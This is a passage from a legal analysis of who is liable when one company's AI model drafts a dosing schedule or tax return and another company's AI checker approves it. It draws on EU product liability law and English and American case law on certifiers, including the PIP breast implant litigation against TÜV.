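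The court's reasoning about effort should also apply to claims for damages. Opening the cases would have taken Mostafavi little effort and would almost certainly have exposed the fabrications. An expert witness for the patient could likewise argue that a pharmacist would almost certainly have caught a tenfold overdose at a glance. The argument would be much weaker if finding the error required repeating hours of specialist analysis.

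### What would make an approval count

To rely on an approval, the clinic would first have to show that the approval covered the error. An approval like those from Vercel's risk classifier is not evidence that a dose is right. The clinic would need a record showing that the checker had compared this dose with this patient's age, weight and other medicines.

The clinic would also have to justify choosing company B. In *Haseldine* the owners could point to a competent firm in an established trade. The clinic would need figures for how often B's model misses dosing errors, preferably errors in company A's drafts, and some evidence that the two models do not fail on the same cases. If it had only B's general accuracy score, it would have done little to check whether B was competent at this task.

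Whether the check replaced human review or was added to it may matter most. Suppose that company A gets 200 schedules wrong, that the clinic's staff catch 70% of errors when they read carefully, and that B's model catches 60%. If the staff read every schedule, 60 errors reach patients. If the clinic replaces human review with the model, 80 do. If it uses both, and the staff still catch 70% of the errors the model missed, 24 do. But if the staff relax because they see "approved" and catch only 30%, 56 errors reach patients, almost as many as with careful staff alone.

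A clinic would have a good argument that it had been careful if it could show that it added B's model as a check while its staff kept reading the schedules. A clinic that had cut its pharmacists' hours because the model was approving the schedules would struggle to make that argument, even though the model had approved the fatal dose for both.

The outcome can depend on the deployer's records. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Mandagere explains that when a defendant's breach has made something hard to prove, an English court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. If a clinic ought to have saved the draft, the model versions and the checker's comments but kept only the word "approved", the court could resolve doubts against it.

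A clinic that does all of this well may still have to pay the patient. Good records and a careful choice of checker are a defence to a claim that the clinic was negligent, but not to a claim under a non-delegable duty if company A or company B was careless. In that case the approval is mainly useful afterwards, when the clinic tries to recover money from the two companies.

The accountant does not have the client in its physical care, so *Woodland* is unlikely to apply. But the client has a contract with the accountant, which normally includes a promise to use reasonable care and skill. Someone who makes that promise is generally liable for the carelessness of anyone they use to do the work, so the accountant could be liable if company B was careless. The contract also allows the client to claim against the accountant for purely financial loss, which may not be possible against company B.

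The approval is most useful to the accountant if neither company was careless, because the dispute is then about the accountant's own conduct. If the return applied a flat rate where the law uses brackets, the approval is a poor excuse, because an accountant who had read the return should have noticed. If it broke an obscure rule that most competent accountants would also have missed, the accountant would probably not have been negligent even without an approval. The approval matters most for errors between these extremes, where reasonable accountants might disagree about whether to check a line by hand. Telling the client about the AI would help with openness, but Mandagere notes, in discussing lawyers, that disclosure does not excuse a lack of care.

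## Does product liability reach the producer, the checker or both?

A patient would find it hard to prove that company A or company B was careless, because most of the evidence is on the company's own computers. Product liability is strict, so the patient does not have to prove carelessness.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that companies place on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules continue to cover earlier products. A dosing model that company A launched in October 2026 would start under the old rules. It would come under the new ones if A substantially changed it after 8 December, for example through an update that gave it a new purpose and raised the risk. The directive does not apply in England.

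### Which states have adopted it

A directive does not apply directly between a patient and a company, so each EU state has to pass its own law to implement this one by 9 December. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

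Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 5 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before its parliament on 4 December. In a state that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient there could be worse off than one in Germany.

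The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules, but some differences remain. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, notes that Finland's draft omits a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany and most other states with drafts keep it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to get help with proof.

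### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Recital 13, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the directive's articles, includes software that customers use through the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Company A is therefore the manufacturer of its drafting model. If A is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or A's authorised representative in the EU.

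A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as its manufacturer. Microsoft would be the manufacturer of its Researcher tool even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models write and review the output. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

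A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. A clinic that only subscribes to both models is a user, and the directive does not make it liable. But a clinic that connects the two models, writes their instructions and lets approved doses go straight to the ward may have developed its own dosing system. If so, it would be strictly liable to its patients for the whole system. No court has tested this reading, and the clinic would argue that it had only configured two finished products.

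### When a model is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What this particular clinic knew does not affect that expectation. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use or misuse it, whether it can learn after sale, and how it is likely to interact with other products.

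It is unclear whether one wrong answer is a defect. Suppose A's model gets 2% of schedules wrong and A tells every customer so. A will argue that people expect drafting software to make mistakes, while the patient will argue that nobody expects a tenfold overdose from software sold for dosing. The warning helps A only a little, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

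The outcome may depend on whether a court judges each output separately or the model as a whole, which the directive does not settle. If one glass bottle in 10,000 explodes, that bottle is defective even if the others are sound. A court that treats each output like a bottle would find A liable for almost every harmful mistake. If the court instead judged the model as a whole, it would ask whether the error rate was acceptable, which is much more like a negligence case.

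Under Article 7, when the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. Its manufacturer can be liable to the people a silent alarm failed to warn, even though the alarm did not start the fire. Company B's model, the checker, fails in much the same way when it approves a fatal dose.

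This is only one factor among several, so a missed error is not automatically a defect. B would point out that a checker that catches 60% of errors makes patients safer than no checker. The patient would reply that nobody would accept a smoke alarm that stayed silent in four fires out of ten. B's description of its product would also matter, since people expect less of a tool sold as a second opinion than of one sold as a safety gate. B's checker would not become defective just because a better one was released later.

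### Which losses it covers

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and destruction of data, unless the data are used for any professional purpose. The patient can recover resulting financial losses, such as lost wages and the cost of care. National law decides whether the patient can also recover for pain and suffering.

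The accountant's client has no claim under the directive against either company. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. The directive would cover a tax program that wiped the client's family photographs, but it does not cover one that costs the client 900,000 euros. If the client is a company, it has no claim for any kind of loss, because only human beings are entitled to compensation.

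ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for AI agents that handle money. A business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when it loses someone's money. JPMorgan makes the customer bear the losses its agent causes. The tax client therefore has to rely on contract law or negligence.

### How the patient can prove it

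The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

First, once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include summaries the company has to compile for the purpose. The patient could ask B for the log of this check, the model version and B's own tests of how often the model misses dosing errors. If B refuses, the court presumes that the checker was defective.

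Only the parties to the case have this duty to disclose evidence. A patient who sues A alone may have no right under the directive to see B's records, because recital 43 leaves evidence from third parties to national law. That is a good reason to sue both companies. The patient may not know at first that a second model checked the dose, but the three-year time limit does not start until the patient knows, or reasonably should know, which company is responsible.

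The second is a set of presumptions that the company can try to rebut. A court presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or when the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that harm. A tenfold overdose has a fair chance of counting as an obvious malfunction of A's model. A malfunction is less obvious in B's model, because a checker that misses an error may seem to be working normally.

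In complex cases, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

If the patient establishes a defect and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. An overdose is a typical result of a faulty dose checker. B could still rebut the presumption with records showing that the clinic's staff habitually overrode the checker's rejections.

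### Does the missed check reduce the producer's liability?

Company A cannot reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that B's model should have caught the mistake. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce a company's liability, even if it contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. If a manufacturer stays fully liable when someone deliberately abuses its product, it should stay liable when someone merely fails to notice its mistake. The same applies if the clinic's pharmacist should have noticed the dose. Only fault by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce what A owes.

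The check can still help A at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the drafting model was defective. A could argue that its drafting tool was sold for use with an independent check and was safe enough when used that way. The court may consider A's instructions, but it must also consider foreseeable use. A could foresee that some checks would fail, because checking models have missed a large share of errors in published tests.

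A has a complete defense if the checker introduced the mistake, as reviewing models sometimes do. If B's model changes a correct 1 milligram to 10, A's draft was not defective, so the patient can pursue B but not A.

### Other defences

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, updates or a lack of safety updates still under its control. If B's checker starts missing more errors after A updates its model, B can hardly argue that the defect arose after the sale, because it could have updated the checker too.

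A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for B, because B could have discovered by testing that its model misses overdoses, even if it could not have predicted that the model would miss this particular one.

### Is a wrong answer a product or only information?

A's most interesting defence may be that the patient was harmed by information. Under recital 13, information is not a product, and product liability does not apply to the content of files such as e-books. A dosing schedule is a page of text that has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it.

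The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old directive. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the qualities of the printed paper.

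The mistake resembles the tenfold dose, but the reasoning probably does not apply to A's model. The newspaper only carried advice that a person had written, whereas A's model generates the advice, so a wrong dose comes directly from how the product works. Recital 13 lists AI systems among the software that counts as a product and says that software can cause damage "through its execution".

Other examples in the recitals support the same reading. One is a smoke alarm, which only gives a warning. The directive can also cover a service that supplies traffic data to a navigation system, even though traffic data are information. If wrong answers always fell outside the directive, so would most language models, which would make little sense for a law that deliberately includes AI.

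The exclusion may still apply once the output leaves the software. If someone printed the schedule in a handbook and another clinic copied the dose from it, the handbook would be much like the newspaper. The injured patient might still be able to sue A over the model, but would find it harder to prove that a defect in the model caused the harm.

### Is the checker a manufacturer?

Langenbucher (2026) concludes in *AI Gatekeepers* that certifiers are not manufacturers under the new directive. She writes about auditors, start-ups and notified bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the law. These certifiers don't make the products they certify, so strict liability doesn't apply to them. The directive widened the definition of a manufacturer to include software companies but left certifiers out. An injured person can sue them only under national law, usually for careless certification.

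This argument is persuasive for the businesses she describes, but company B may not be one of them. Langenbucher notes that her term "AI gatekeeper" does not imply that an AI does the checking. An auditor such as Schellman sells a service, its staff's judgment, and under recital 17 the directive does not apply to services as such. B, by contrast, sells software. It didn't make A's model, but it is the manufacturer of the checking model. The patient would claim that B's own product was defective because it failed at its only purpose.

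B might reply that it also sells a service, since the clinic pays for each check and never installs anything. That argument is weak, because Recital 13 treats software supplied as a service as a product. It gets stronger as people do more of the work. If B's model only flags schedules for B's own pharmacists, who then decide, B looks more like an auditor. Companies that combine a checking model with human reviewers fall somewhere between a product supplier and an auditor, and the directive gives no test for classifying them.

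B's liability also depends on who combined the two models. A *component* is anything, including software, that a manufacturer builds into or connects with a product. A *related service* is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and it counts as a component. If A builds B's checker into its own dosing product, A is liable for the whole product, including the checker. B is also liable if a defect in the checker made the product defective, and the patient can claim in full from either company. Anthropic seems to be in B's position as the supplier of Claude inside Microsoft's Critique, at least for injuries.

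A component maker has an extra defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. If A told B to check only spelling and formatting, B could avoid liability for a wrong dose.

In the clinic case, the clinic connected the two models itself, so A is not responsible for B's checker unless A authorised or consented to the connection. Under recital 18, providing a technical way to connect, or recommending certain brands, is not consent. B can still be sued, because under recital 36 an injured person can sue the maker of a component that someone else added if the component is itself a product, and a checking model sold separately is one.

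On this reading, the patient can sue both companies. A company that sells an automated check should not escape liability by calling the check a "certifier". But this reading rests only on the directive's wording, and no court has yet ruled on it.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, including claims for purely financial loss where national law allows them. According to Langenbucher, it would not have covered certifiers either, and the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. The accountant's client has to rely on national law alone.

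*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives an injured person no right to sue for damages, so it is a poor substitute for a liability law for the patient or the tax client.

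### The United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts there also distinguish products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product. A dosing model is much more like a chart than a book because it too is used as a technical tool.

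In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial court. To rely on it, the patient would attribute the overdose to a design failure, while A would attribute it to bad content.

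In the US, unlike in the EU, A may also be able to argue that the missed check ended its liability. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the case law. Under section 452, a third party's failure to prevent harm is normally not a superseding cause, meaning one that frees the original wrongdoer from liability. It becomes one if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the third party.

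A would argue that the duty shifted when the clinic hired B to check every dose. That argument would be stronger if A's contract made the clinic responsible for checking, and weaker if A had advertised its drafts as ready to use. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), Ford had left the final inspection of its cars to its dealers. The Supreme Court of California held that Ford could not escape strict liability by pointing to something a dealer had done or failed to do. But B is not A's dealer, and A did not choose it.

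California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Some AI developers had tried to use this argument, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*.

The law prevents A from blaming its model for inventing the dose, B from blaming its model for approving it, and the clinic from blaming either model for acting alone. But it does not make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. So A could tell a California jury that B should have caught the error, but under the EU directive that argument would not reduce what A owes the patient.

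The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Unless Congress enacts it, whether AI is a product depends on the state and the court.

The accountant's client does little better under American product liability than under the EU directive. Most states leave purely financial losses to contract law and do not allow strict liability claims for them. The client could sue the accountant, and perhaps company B for a careless statement. In California, Assembly Bill 316 would help slightly, because it isn't limited to physical injury. If the client had another valid claim against company B, the bill would prevent B from arguing in its defense that its model had approved the return on its own.

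## When does a certifier owe a duty to people it never dealt with?

Company B promised the clinic, not the patient, that its model would check each schedule. To sue B for negligence, the patient must show that B owed them a duty of care that does not come from that contract. The EU's product liability directive lets people claim for some injuries without showing such a duty, but it does not help an English patient or the accountant's client.

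In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York case about accountants who had missed a fraud, Judge Cardozo gave the classic warning against duties to strangers, which was that they could create liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". *Liability of a Testing Company to Third Parties*, a law journal note, applies the same warning to companies that test and approve products. The warning has less force for these companies, because an exploding fire extinguisher injures only the people near it, while a wrong audit can mislead everyone who reads it.

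### The American rule for injuries

Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers people who agree to provide a service to one person that protects another. The patient would have to show that B undertook a service for the clinic, paid or unpaid, and should have recognised that it was necessary to protect patients. The patient would also have to show that B was careless and that this led to physical harm.

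The patient must then also show that B's carelessness increased the risk of harm, that B took over a duty the clinic owed the patient, or that the harm happened because the clinic or the patient relied on the check.

An early application to a certifier is *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Allen Hempstead was helping put out a fire at a Virginia apartment complex when the extinguisher a colleague was using exploded and injured him. He sued the manufacturer and Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the non-profit company that had tested the model for the manufacturer and listed it as meeting UL's standards. Local rules let the fire official rely on such a listing when deciding which extinguishers a building could install.

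UL argued that it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead. The judge found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability, but thought a Virginia court would probably apply section 324A. Assuming that UL had been careless, he concluded that its approval had plainly increased the danger to Hempstead, and he refused to dismiss the claim before trial. The case therefore supports a duty but does not show that UL breached it.

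UL also said that the manufacturer had caused the explosion by brazing the metal badly, contrary to the approved design. A firm that certifies a whole AI system could use a similar defence when one output goes wrong. That defence would not help B, because its model examined the specific schedule that injured the patient.

Whether B "increased the risk" depends on what its check is compared with, and that could decide the patient's case. The judge in *Hempstead* compared a careless approval with a careful one, and on that comparison almost any careless check increases the risk. The later *Restatement (Third)* compares the risk with what it would have been if nobody had undertaken the service. B could then argue again that an imperfect check left patients safer than no check.

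The patient could answer that the clinic relied on the check and stopped having its staff read the schedules, which left patients less safe if careful staff would have caught more errors than the model.

B can owe this duty without having any power over the clinic. In *Santillo v. Chambersburg Engineering* (1985), an employer had hired a consulting firm to inspect its plant and recommend safety improvements. The firm apparently had no authority to carry them out, but a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that it owed a duty to a worker injured by a machine it had inspected. The firm had taken on part of the employer's duty to its workers. A clinic that pays B to look for overdoses has likewise handed over part of its duty to its patients, even if B's model can only advise.

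### A seal on a pair of shoes

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (California Court of Appeal, 1969), the certifier had no power to block a product's sale. Hearst published *Good Housekeeping*, which let advertisers use its seal and told readers it had satisfied itself that the products were good. A woman bought shoes that carried the seal, slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. She claimed that Hearst had either never tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

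The court let her case go ahead, deciding only that her allegations, if true, amounted to a valid claim. It reasoned that Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, to get people to buy them, so it had to take ordinary care before issuing the seal. Hearst could not defend the words "good ones" as mere opinion, because it had presented itself as an independent examiner with special knowledge. The seal promised only a refund or replacement, but that did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury.

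It may not matter that the patient has never heard of B, whereas the woman had seen the seal and relied on it. The court drew on section 311 of the *Restatement*, under which someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to the person who acts on it and to third persons whom the speaker should expect that action to endanger. The clinic acted on B's approval, and B should have expected a wrong approval to endanger the patient.

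The court rejected strict liability because Hearst had never claimed to examine each pair of shoes. At most it had looked at samples, so it should not be liable for a manufacturing defect in a single pair. B does claim to examine each schedule, so this reason would not protect it, although B could still argue that it did not make or supply the schedule.

In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal held that a magazine was not liable for a product it had advertised but not endorsed. A company whose platform only passes A's draft to the clinic would be in much the same position.

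Food audits come closer to certifying a whole system. In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. Shortly before, an auditor working for Primus Labs had inspected the farm's packing operation and rated it "superior", with a score of 96%. The farm went bankrupt, and victims and their families sued Primus along with the distributor and retailers. Primus argued that it owed nothing to people who ate the melons. The litigation ended largely in settlements, so it produced no authoritative ruling on the auditor's duty. Injured people have reason to sue certifiers because the company that made the product may have no money left.

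### The English tests

English law on careless statements starts with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference. The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care without a contract if they take responsibility for the information and the other person reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case because Heller had given its reference "without responsibility".

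In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought shares in a company, took it over, and then sued its auditors, alleging that the audited accounts showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company's managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

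*Caparo* is also the usual source for a three-part test. The harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough (*proximity*), and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. The Supreme Court narrowed the test's use in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), saying that judges should follow earlier cases that already establish a duty and weigh fairness only in new situations. The patient would therefore want a precedent about a certifier and a physical injury.

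### A ship and an aircraft

The precedent least helpful to the patient is the House of Lords' decision in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995). In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a loaded cargo ship sailing from South America to Italy, developed cracks in its hull. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) inspected it off Puerto Rico. NKK is a classification society, a private body that inspects ships, and owners can hardly insure or hire out a ship that has lost its classification.

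The surveyor first recommended permanent repairs, which would have required unloading the cargo and dry-docking the ship. After the owners objected and made temporary repairs, he let the ship sail. The repairs cracked almost at once, and the ship sank a week later. Nobody died, but cargo worth over $6 million was lost. The law limited the shipowners' liability, so the cargo owners settled with them for about $500,000 and sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million.

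The parties agreed to assume that the surveyor had been careless, that he should have foreseen the danger to the cargo and that his carelessness had caused the loss. The Lords still held, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty. Lord Steyn, who wrote the main speech, accepted that NKK in practice controlled whether the damaged ship could finish its voyage, and he assumed that the relationship was close enough for a duty. He rejected the duty because he thought imposing it would be unfair.

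His main reason was the bargain between the shipowners and the cargo owners. International rules limited what shipowners had to pay, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. If the cargo owners could recover the rest from NKK, NKK would pass the cost back to the shipowners and upset the bargain. NKK was also a non-profit body working for safety at sea, and he feared that societies facing such claims would refuse to inspect the ships that most needed inspecting. He also doubted that the duty could be confined to emergencies, since NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year.

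Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought the surveyor's control made the relationship as close as it could be. A repairer who carelessly left a cover loose would be liable for the ruined cargo, so he saw no reason to excuse a surveyor who told the repairer that the cover was safe. He thought the duty could be limited to avoid endless claims, covering an inspection of a ship in trouble with its cargo on board but not routine surveys. He also thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, and NKK's lawyer was inclined to agree.

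In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector and the Popular Flying Association both owed a duty to a passenger injured in an aircraft they had approved. Collins had assembled the aircraft from a kit. The inspector certified it as airworthy, and the association issued the certificate it needed to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed and injured Perrett, the passenger. The court had not yet decided whether the inspector or the association had been careless.

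Lord Justice Hobhouse refused to apply *Marc Rich* to personal injury because he thought it would be remarkable if someone foreseeably injured by a careless certifier had no claim against it. He said the duty covered any passenger, and his reasoning extended to people on the ground.

*Perrett* is the better precedent for an English patient's claim. The patient, like the passenger, suffered a bodily injury and never agreed to any limit on what they could recover. B would stress how large its liability could be, since a popular checking model could approve 14,500 schedules in a morning. But B sells checks for profit, so it cannot claim NKK's public role, and having many customers is a reason for B to buy insurance. A court following these precedents would probably find that B owed the patient a duty if B had sold its model for checking doses.

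### A gate and an opinion

In both English cases, the certifier could prevent the journey. The aircraft could not lawfully fly without the certificate, and the ship would not have sailed against the surveyor's advice. This power is also central to gatekeeper theory. Langenbucher describes gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt a client's misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), British geologists had tested water from wells in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic. A villager who became ill from arsenic sued, arguing that their report implied the water was safe. The House of Lords rejected his claim, although he had suffered a physical injury. The researchers had no control over the water supply, and nobody had asked them to certify that the water was fit to drink.

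A checking model that releases or blocks every schedule is on the *Perrett* side of this line. No dose leaves the system unless B's model approves it, and B sold the model for that purpose. B might reply that the clinic, not B, made release depend on the model's approval, as GitHub's customers do when they let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. That reply would carry some weight if B had sold only a reviewing tool and the clinic had built the release control itself, but little if B supplied the setting, since B could foresee that customers would use it.

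If B's verdict is only advice, B is less likely to owe a duty, but it still might. In *Clay v Crump* (1963), an English architect told a demolition contractor that it was safe to leave a wall standing. The wall fell on a workman, and the court held that the architect owed the workman a duty although he had only given advice. Santillo's consultants and *Good Housekeeping* could not block anything either. All of these advisers had spoken about the danger that caused the injury and could expect someone to act on what they said.

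The content of the verdict therefore matters as much as the power to block. If B's model returns "dose approved for this patient", B has made a statement about the danger. If it reports only that the schedule is complete and correctly formatted, B is closer to the geologists, who never tested for arsenic. A vague green tick is risky for B, because a court would have to decide how a reasonable clinic would understand it.

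If the check was advisory, a pharmacist read the schedule after B's model checked it and could have stopped the dose. B's best arguments are then that the clinic did not really rely on the model, or that the pharmacist would have let the dose through whatever the model's output. B can make neither argument if the check was a gate that released the dose without anyone reading the schedule.

Some legal systems, including Germany's, sometimes extend a contract's protection to people who aren't party to it. But Germany's highest civil court refused to do this for patients in a case involving TÜV Rheinland, a notified body that had assessed a maker of breast implants, as Winau, Kaiser and colleagues explain in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*.

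### When the loss is only money

The accountant's client has suffered no physical injury, so sections 324A and 311 do not cover the loss. The American rule for careless information that costs people money is section 552 of the *Restatement*. It applies to a person who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. That person is liable for money lost through justified reliance, but only to the person or limited group they mean to guide or know the recipient means to guide.

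This limit protects many certifiers from liability. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.* (2021), a shopper had paid extra for chicken labelled "American Humane Certified" and said that the birds had been treated no better than others. The California Court of Appeal held that she had no claim against the certifier. *Hanberry* requires a physical injury, and section 552 did not apply because the label was meant for everyone who might buy chicken. The court rejected her attempt to narrow the group to shoppers who care about animal welfare. It drew the same line between credit ratings published to everyone and ratings meant for a small class of qualified investors.

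Data-security assessors issue certificates to a narrower audience. A breach at CardSystems, a payment processor, exposed as many as 40 million card accounts. Merrick Bank, which had used CardSystems, sued Savvis, whose business had certified the processor's security, for about $16 million. In *Merrick Bank v. Savvis*, a federal judge in Arizona let at least the claim of careless misrepresentation go ahead in 2010. The bank had a better argument than the chicken buyer because it belonged to a small group of banks that needed such certificates to choose processors. The case seems to have ended without a judgment on whether Savvis had been careless.

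In March 2014, two banks that had issued cards to Target's customers, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued the retailer and the security company Trustwave over the theft of card data from Target. They claimed that Trustwave had examined Target's systems and missed the weaknesses. Trustwave denied that Target had outsourced its data security to it, and the banks soon dropped their claims, so no judge ruled on whether Trustwave owed them a duty. Even if Trustwave had done the work, the banks would have struggled to show that they had relied on it.

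The accountant's client has a stronger case than Leining on the size of the group, because B's model approved one return for one taxpayer, and B knew that accountants would use its approvals for their clients. The purpose of B's check also supports a duty, unlike in *Caparo*, because the check was meant to get this return right.

The client will have difficulty proving reliance on company B, because they relied on the accountant and may never have heard of B. If B's model silently blocks or releases returns, the client has nothing from B to rely on, however much control the model has. The client has a much better claim if the model only advises but the accountant forwards its report with the words "independently verified by company B", especially if B allowed accountants to use its name. The certifier's control helps the claim of someone who has been injured, but someone who has lost money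 mostly needs to show what the certifier told them or meant them to hear.

Even a client who saw the report would face the argument that defeated the cargo owners. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), Lord Goff said that a building's owner cannot ordinarily sue a careless subcontractor for purely financial loss, because the parties have arranged their contracts so that the subcontractor answers only to the main contractor. B is in a similar position. If the client had agreed to cap the accountant's liability at 100,000 euros, a claim against B for the other 800,000 would look much like the cargo owners' claim against NKK. An English court would probably reject it unless B had taken responsibility to the client directly.

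## What did the courts decide when a notified body approved fraudulent breast implants?

In most of the English and American cases on certifiers, courts decided whether the certifier owed a duty but not whether it had been careless. In the litigation over PIP breast implants, courts in several European countries also examined the certifier's conduct. They reviewed the same certifier's inspections of the same factory and reached opposite conclusions about whether it had done its job.

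### How a notified body works

Unlike medicines, medical devices do not need a government licence in the EU. France's medicines agency, ANSM (2024), monitors devices only once they are on sale. Before selling a riskier device, the maker must hire a notified body, usually a private company that an EU state has designated and reported ("notified") to the European Commission. The maker chooses and pays the body.

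According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the notified body had three tasks under the 1993 directive that applied to PIP. It audited the maker's quality system, examined the product's design file, and returned periodically to check that the maker still followed the approved system. If the body was satisfied, the maker could put the CE marking on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The maker remained responsible for the product.

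A notified body therefore mainly checks procedures and paperwork. Its work is closer to Schellman's audit of Intercom than to company B's check of a single medication schedule.

### Thirteen inspections

In October 1997, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. It renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design. The design file specified a Nusil-brand medical silicone gel. But PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court.

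The substitute was a cheap, home-made gel based on industrial silicone. PIP used it at random, so a woman could only find out what was in her implants by having them removed.

Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV inspected PIP's premises thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the gel. ANSM's predecessor received information about possible problems in 2009, and its inspectors found the gel during a two-day visit in March 2010. By then PIP had sold almost a million of the implants. An estimated 400,000 people were victims, mostly in Latin America.

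PIP went into liquidation the same month, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence. Women sued PIP's insurer, their surgeons, the clinics and the health authorities, but TÜV was the obvious company to pursue because it had approved the implants and was still solvent. A lawyer for the victims, Olivier Aumaître, estimated that TÜV could owe 6 billion euros, or 15,000 euros for each victim.

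TÜV argued that it was also a victim, and the French criminal courts agreed, convicting PIP's managers of defrauding it. TÜV could still be sued for damages, because a company that was deceived may also have been careless.

### What the EU court decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for 40,000 euros, arguing that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts found that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

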